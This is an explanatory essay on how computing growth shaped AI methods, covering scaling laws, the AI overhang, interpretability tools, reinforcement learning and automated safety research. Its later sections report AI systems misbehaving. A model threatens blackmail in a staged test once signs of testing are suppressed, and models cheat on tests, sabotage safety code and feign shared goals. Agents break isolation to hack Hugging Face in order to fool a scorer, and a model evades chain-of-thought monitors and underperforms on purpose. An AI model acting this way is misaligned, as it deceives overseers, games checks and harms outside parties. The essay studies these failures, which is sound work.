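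AlexNet is also an example of what Sevilla and Moreno worried about. Vision researchers could explain what their hand-designed programs measured, but nobody had chosen AlexNet's 60 million weights or could say what most of them did. The opaque method won because it was much more accurate than any method researchers understood.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

Language models followed the same path with far more computing. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

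6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

GPT-3 closely resembled its predecessor GPT-2 but was more than 100 times larger. It could do some tasks when given a few examples in its input, without further training.

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would be better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had published scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing to its loss. Loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Some loss is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls roughly as a power of the computing used:

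excess loss ≈ constant × computing^(−0.093)

The exponent comes from a later measurement on small transformers. With this exponent, ten times as much computing reduces the excess loss by about 19%, and a hundred times as much by about 35%. These gains are small for the cost, but developers could predict them before paying for a large training run. The formula does not predict which new abilities a lower loss will bring.

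Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on bigger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Researchers call this the "Chinchilla" rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. By that rule, the computing used for GPT-3 should have trained a network of about 50 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

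### Jones's essay on the AI overhang

A few weeks after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, published the essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). He argued that companies could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, and had not done so only because they did not realise they could. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

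His argument was mainly about money. GPT-3's computing had cost an estimated $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so one of them could easily spend $1 billion on a model. He also thought computing could become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate was based on a price of about $1,000 for a petaflop-day, which is a day's work by a machine doing 10^15 operations a second. With the cheapest consumer cards, the price would be about $25, although he doubted anyone could reach that in practice.

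Jones then looked for obstacles. A model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's computing would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, and he thought the world's books alone held enough. Connecting 500,000 chips would be much harder than connecting 500. GPT-3 had used about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a few companies scaling up a hundredfold could use up the whole supply. The published scaling laws also seemed to break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days, and a reader of the essay pointed out that GPT-3 had already used about 3,600.

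Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to check his forecast.

| Model | Year | Training operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Over 10^25 | Over 30 times |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | Over 10^26 | Over 300 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | About 1,600 times |

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's July 2026 summary still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest publicly known.

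Jones was wrong about the timing. Nine months later, nobody had publicly attempted a hundredfold increase, and Jones called his essay "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still believed companies could afford much larger projects, but he had found that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was harder than he expected. One commenter thought Google's researchers could have built such models but did not believe in scaling.

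He was right that the money was available. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in just under three years and a thousandfold in a little over four. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together account for the fivefold growth. Most of the growth has therefore come from higher spending.

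So the surplus Jones identified was mostly in company budgets. The chips for a hundredfold increase did not yet exist in large enough numbers, and companies had to order them, build data centres and learn to run much larger clusters. Stein-Perlman defines overhang by how quickly developers could scale up their largest runs. By that definition there was an overhang in 2020, but it was smaller than one would estimate from budgets alone. People also had several years to study the intermediate models, which a sudden jump would not have allowed.

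### How much room is left

The room for another rapid increase depends on how much of the world's computing the leading companies already use. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to the top laboratories, so these laboratories can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing used in training runs.

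Developers have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, which leading developers would reach in about 2027.

A single site could still support a much larger training run than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. Running at a third of full speed for three months, it would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times Grok 4's total, but the owner would have to stop using the machines for anything else.

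A larger training run does not guarantee a much better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 much better than smaller competitors such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had discovered by using much of their computing power for experiments.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

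Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a program do better for a while, but as computing gets cheaper, others overtake them with search or learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

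AlexNet outperformed systems that used hand-designed features, which fits Sutton's argument well. But convolutional networks like AlexNet also contain human knowledge, namely that an object looks the same wherever it is in a picture. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in 2019. In chess, too, brute-force search would have achieved little without pruning.

A later experiment supports a more moderate version of Sutton's claim. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images, giving them very little built-in knowledge of pictures. The transformers did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but as well or better after training on up to 300 million. Built-in knowledge substituted for data and computing, and it became less valuable as these became plentiful.

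Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, explained this history differently in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can succeed because it suits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. In her account, neural networks fell behind other methods for decades because ordinary processors ran them badly, and they succeeded when video games happened to create a market for chips that ran them well. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) describes training a network with a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with graphics processors, when earlier projects of that size had used thousands of ordinary processor cores.

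Hooker's view is hard to test because nobody can observe how the losing ideas would have done on better-suited machines. Capsule networks are one suggestive case. Hinton proposed them in 2017 as an improvement on convolutional networks, but they need operations that graphics processors handle badly, and few people have tried them at a large scale. They might have failed even on hardware that suited them.

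The two views are compatible. Sutton's explains why methods that use a lot of computation tend to win, and Hooker's helps explain which of those methods succeed. Their implications for safety differ. If Sutton is right, developers will keep abandoning methods whose workings people designed and understand. Hooker's argument leaves open the possibility that a more understandable method exists but has never had suitable hardware.

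### Whether better algorithms also depend on computing

Both arguments treat algorithms and computing as separate, but the value of a new algorithm may depend on how much computing its user has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

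Researchers removed newer components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the combined improvement over the older type of network was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

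They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale. They extended this trend to a typical 2023 training run of about 10^22 operations and got the following estimates.

| Change | Estimated saving in computing |
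|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla balance of network size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

Transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the savings from both depend on scale. For someone using only 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware that doubles in performance every two years.

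The figures for 2023 are extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, perhaps because of better data or many small improvements that the experiments left out. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, as Hooker's argument would predict, so better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. But the comparison counts operations instead of hours, so the transformer's advantage does not come only from running faster on graphics processors.

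If the result holds, people need a lot of computing even to recognise a good idea, because its advantage may be small or absent in a small experiment. DeepMind, for example, trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing from energy, chip supply or regulation could also slow algorithmic progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their evidence but offers another explanation, which is that developers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more computing every year. If computing stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms. The paper also describes an extreme case that amounts to

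capability = *T* × min(*A*, *T*)

where *T* is training computing and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. In a world like this, a sudden supply of ideas would bring little until hardware caught up, so an algorithmic breakthrough could not release a large overhang.

### Whether understanding came with the speed

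Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, developed well after the networks did. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how one of those models answered individual questions. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even a short question took hours to analyze.

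Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it could put into words. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. Choose a layer, and use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in its numbers would alter the final layer, for the same token and every later one.
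3. Average these effects over all the texts. The average is a single table of numbers, *J*, for that layer. It keeps the model's general tendency to say a word and removes whatever was peculiar to one text.
4. For a new text, multiply the layer's numbers, *h*, by *J*. Then apply *W*, the model's own final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

In symbols,

word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

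where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the internal state makes the model likely to say, now or later.

The researchers then tested whether the model used these patterns. They asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so all four calculations used the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), deleting the strongest patterns throughout a text left the model fluent and able to recall facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost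 to zero.

The lens is useful in safety testing. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In the normal test, the model never threatened to blackmail him. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for those words, the model sometimes threatened him. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was a test.

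The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so an overseer who relied on it could miss a plan that has no simple name. It also does not explain how the model arrived at the words it lists. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two outside neuroscientists who questioned the team while the work was in progress. The report changed partly in response, but the commentary does not independently repeat the experiments.

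Faster hardware contributed to these findings mainly by making the models possible. LeCun's network of 10,000 weights did no multi-step reasoning for researchers to study. The lens needs little computing compared with training, and it uses backpropagation, which was already known in the 1980s. The idea of a "global workspace", a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use, also dates from that decade.

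For safety, the lens is a tool for active oversight, in Sevilla and Moreno's terms. It can reveal some of what a model is about to do, but not what goals the model should have. The delay between a system's appearance and an account of how it works seems to be getting shorter. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts about six years after DeepMind announced it. The study of Sonnet 4.5 came out about nine months after Anthropic released the model, and the public was using the model throughout those months.

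## Reinforcement learning on language models and reward hacking

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token of existing text. Since 2024, developers have added a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The basic mathematics dates from 1992, but the method became practical for general-purpose systems only once large pretrained networks existed. It also brought a well-documented safety problem called reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing the intended task. This makes reinforcement learning a good test of Sevilla and Moreno's worry that more computing power would bring less safe algorithms into use.

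### How policy-gradient learning works

Ronald Williams published the basic method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a language model, the action is the next token and the policy is the network itself. After each attempt, REINFORCE changes the network's weights, θ, by

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt)

- R is the reward for the attempt.
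- b is the baseline, usually the average reward of recent attempts.
- ∇ log π(attempt) is the direction that makes this attempt more likely.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The formula makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and attempts with below-average rewards less likely, regardless of how they earned those rewards.

Suppose a model answers "17 × 3" with 51 in 20% of its attempts and with 41 in the rest. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the baseline, which is the average reward, is 0.2. If the model has one adjustable score per answer and the learning rate is 1, a single correct attempt raises the probability of 51 from 20% to 47%. A wrong attempt raises it only to 21%, because a reward of 0 is close to the baseline, so the model learns mostly from its successes when success is rare.

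Steps this large can wreck a policy after one lucky attempt. In 2017 John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits step size. PPO compares an attempt's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and gives no credit for further change once the two differ by more than a set amount, often 20%. In the example, that would remove any incentive to raise the probability of 51 above 24% in one round.

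Neither method could train a general system from scratch. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about one chance in 10^47 of producing a particular ten-token answer. Until it succeeds once, every attempt earns 0 and the weights do not change. Even then, a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer is.

Games suited the method better, because players score points often and computers can simulate games with little computation. Even so, the program that OpenAI trained with PPO to play the video game Dota 2 needed the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play.

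### What changed from 2024

Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes to learn from, and pretraining makes them possible. A model that has learned from trillions of tokens may already solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published few details of o1's training, but DeepSeek described its own method, most fully in Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

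The simplest version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned like this:

1. Start with a pretrained network, without showing it any examples of how people reason.
2. Give it a problem with a known answer and collect a group of attempts.
3. Have a program check each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests.
4. Score each attempt relative to its group, as (reward − group average) / standard deviation.
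5. Make the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, within limits like PPO's.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more frequent in its reasoning, although nobody had given it examples of them. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a 2024 American contest for strong high-school students, where the average entrant scored about 38%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same pretrained network, scored 39.2% on the same contest.

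This was possible because the reward was quick to compute. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the main sources of reward for language models as automatic checks, human judgement, a learned reward model and another language model acting as a judge. A program can compare millions of final answers with an answer key in the several minutes a person might take to mark one long proof.

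### How much of the change was hardware

Guo and colleagues published the computing time for each stage, and Epoch AI estimated the time for pretraining. Both assume that an hour on one Nvidia H800 chip costs $2.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base network | About 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing example data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
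| Training the final model, R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Everything after pretraining took about 5.5% as much computing as pretraining itself. The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for just over eight days. (The figures leave out earlier experiments on smaller models.)

The hardware therefore mattered mainly for pretraining the network. By the formula used above for GPT-3, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, ten times as many as GPT-3. DeepSeek's failures are evidence that a strong network was necessary. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on networks with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and did not improve meaningfully on the contest problems. Networks with 32 billion weights or more improved a lot. *rSIM* (2025) also reports a failure, with a network of only half a billion weights.

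Suitable training data partly made up for a smaller network. A 7-billion-weight network that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics scored 22.3% on the contest after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

The new group method contributed less than either. In DeepSeek's comparison, carefully tuned PPO came close to it. Its main advantage was that it didn't need the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which is about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's combination of tree search and self-improvement, but there are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and the team could not get the model to keep improving.

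Once a large model could reason, smaller ones could learn to reason from its outputs with little compute. DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of 800,000 training examples and trained smaller networks on them. One had 1.5 billion weights, which made it much smaller than the networks on which reinforcement learning had failed. It scored 28.9% on the contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model.

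### Why rewarding results invites reward hacking

Suppose a model solves 10% of its programming tasks when it works honestly. In one attempt out of a hundred, it instead makes the test program stop early and report success, which works 90% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, honest work earns 99 rewards and cheating earns 9, so the average reward is 0.108. An honest attempt earns 0.1 on average, slightly below that average, and a cheating one earns 0.9. Training will therefore make cheating more common, even though honest work has earned 92% of the rewards so far.

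DeepSeek saw a version of this when it used a learned reward model, a network trained to rate how helpful an answer is. Over about 700 training steps, the ratings rose while the model's success on programming contest problems fell. Guo and colleagues found it more reliable to base rewards on automatic checks or on a language model that compares short answers with a known correct one. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also concludes that rule-based rewards reduce reward hacking. However, a rule can reward only what someone has stated precisely, and Guo and colleagues did not think their methods would extend easily to long pieces of writing.

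Developers could reward each step of the reasoning instead of the result. DeepSeek tried this and abandoned it because it was hard to define a step or to check reliably whether one was right. The team also expected any model trained to judge the steps to be open to reward hacking.

Theorists had described the problem long before. In 2003 Hutter discussed agents that tamper with their own reward, and in 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed reward hacking among its main topics. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a stand-in measure and the true goal it replaces "unhackable" if improving the stand-in can never make the true outcome worse. They proved that, when every randomised policy is possible, this holds only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. Almost any imperfect measure can therefore be hacked in principle, although the proof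 does not show that training will find the hack.

### Anthropic's study of broader misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a language model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also develop worse kinds of misbehaviour. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, its results also worsened on tests of misbehaviour unrelated to coding.

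When the researchers asked the model to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. It reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools.

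The researchers also tried adding one line to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model that breaks a rule without being punished learns to break rules in general, and that permission to cheat prevents this because no rule is being broken. Preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied also reduced the broader misbehaviour.

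The study was designed to provoke the effect, using documents about cheating and tasks chosen because they were vulnerable to it. It shows that reward hacking can lead to other, worse behaviour, but gives little indication of how often this happens in normal training.

### Cheating that made a model hard to measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 programming tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

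| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The lowest estimate is roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This estimate may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. The highest estimate assumes it could have solved all of them.

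METR did not consider any of the three robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It also noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions.

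The uncertainty may matter as much for safety as the cheating, because developers decide which precautions a model needs partly by testing what it can do. Here the results varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule.

### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

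Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task demands. The instructions forbade other methods, so the agents looked for a way to deceive the automated scorer and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from Hugging Face's private data.

METR examined the reasons that 100 of the agents gave in their chains of thought for joining, allowing more than one reason each. Of these agents, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 cited getting passwords or shared computing resources. Getting at the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

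Most of the effort was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they did not submit them because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

These findings are what one would expect from systems trained to maximise a score, but they do not establish that the training caused the behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain why the agents took orders from one another, and the impossible tasks gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such behaviour.

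The evidence on motives is also rough. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents' reasons and did not have time to check the results carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. (The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.)

### Readable reasoning and its limits

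Investigators could study the agents' motives only because the agents had written out their reasoning. Developers encouraged long chains of thought because they improved the answers, and then found that people and other AI systems could read them for signs of trouble. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against the chain of thought, since penalising bad thoughts there would teach a model to hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating also somewhat reassured METR, because a company that catches this would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too.

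In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. One evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company.

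The same document reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra had more control than its predecessor over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Most of the evidence came from tests in which testers told the model to hide.

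Together, these results are hard to interpret. METR had warned in June that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to avoid detection. The 0% result may reflect a real improvement, but the main tool for checking this had become weaker in the same model. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought, such as looking at a model's internal numbers.

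The wish to save computation is one source of pressure toward less readable reasoning. Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more of its work in internal numbers before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Bostrom's concern was that plentiful hardware would encourage opaque methods, but here the wish to use less hardware encourages them.

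DeepSeek had already found that its models tended to mix languages in their reasoning unless they were rewarded for sticking to one. Adding that reward kept the text readable and left the models about as good at mathematics, but made them slightly worse at programming.

### Whether this was a compute overhang

Reinforcement learning created an overhang by Stein-Perlman's definition, because developers could scale it up quickly. DeepSeek had used about one-eighteenth as much computing for it as for pretraining, so a company could multiply that share many times over with chips it already owned. In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

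Reinforcement learning on language models fits Sevilla and Moreno's picture of a dormant algorithm less well. Faster chips alone would not have made REINFORCE work on a network with random weights. It also needed transformers, pretraining on a large part of the internet, and collections of problems with checkable answers, all of which somebody had to think of. Hardware and insight are also hard to separate, since DeepSeek's idea failed on small networks and a researcher with only small networks might have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues found the same difficulty with transformers, whose advantage is small at small scale.

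The claim about safety holds up better, with one qualification. Before reinforcement learning, developers mostly fine-tuned models on examples that people had written or chosen and could read in advance. With reinforcement learning, developers know which results will be rewarded, but not which methods the model will discover. Little can go wrong in arithmetic, where the check almost exactly matches the goal. The danger comes from tasks whose goal nobody has stated precisely. Sevilla and Moreno thought no computer could fill this gap in formalisation.

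More computing makes that gap more dangerous. Suppose a model finds a particular loophole once in a million attempts on average. A training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a run of 10 million is almost certain to. Developers can use some of the extra computing to look for loopholes first, but they have to be able to recognise one.

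## AI systems as safety researchers: whether compute can be turned into insight

Developers could also spend extra computing on AI systems that do research, including research on how to make AI safe. This is the strongest challenge to the view that speed brings no insight. When Sevilla and Moreno wrote in 2019, computers ran algorithms and people had the ideas. If AI systems can have ideas too, the challenge goes like this:

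1. An AI system that can do a researcher's work needs only computing power to run.
2. More computing power therefore buys more research.
3. Some of that research can be about safety.
4. A surplus of computing power would therefore lead to new safety theory.

Automated safety research is already cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports spending about $4 an hour to run each automated researcher, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

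However, Sevilla and Moreno thought the obstacle in alignment was formalising the problems. The argument that AI systems can turn compute into insight therefore holds only if they can formulate problems as well as solve them. It also applies mainly to ordinary chips, because nobody knows how to run large language models faster on a quantum computer.

### Safety problems that have a score

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each fault had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

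share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results the other agents have posted.
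2. Choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model.
4. Train the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and post the result.

On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

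The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities, a problem that a few rounds of testing might have fixed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck.

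Before the agents started, people had made these problems precise by choosing the faults and building the benchmarks. The agents then looked for practical solutions, most of which built on published methods. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing excessive agreement trained the model on its own better answers, an extension of earlier work. An AI judge rated the human ideas about as novel as the agents' ideas.

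The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. The monitors caught the cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research questions that have no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no benchmark to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model expects.

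The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for their own running costs, and separate chips for experiments. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

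The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents did worse when those hypotheses ran into difficulties. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small tests within 14 hours, dropped them all, and argued in its paper that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

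More computing would not have helped these two agents, since both left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days and produced a paper with similar faults.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, a bias they acknowledge. The limits may also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in fifteen months AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published studies in one benchmark to nearly all of them, though reproducing a study is a task with a known answer.

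The human authors had stated their questions without specifying what data would answer them or what result would count as an answer. The agents did worst at making those choices, which is a small version of formalisation.

### Mathematics written by machine

Mathematics gives better evidence that compute can produce theory. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, about 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent.

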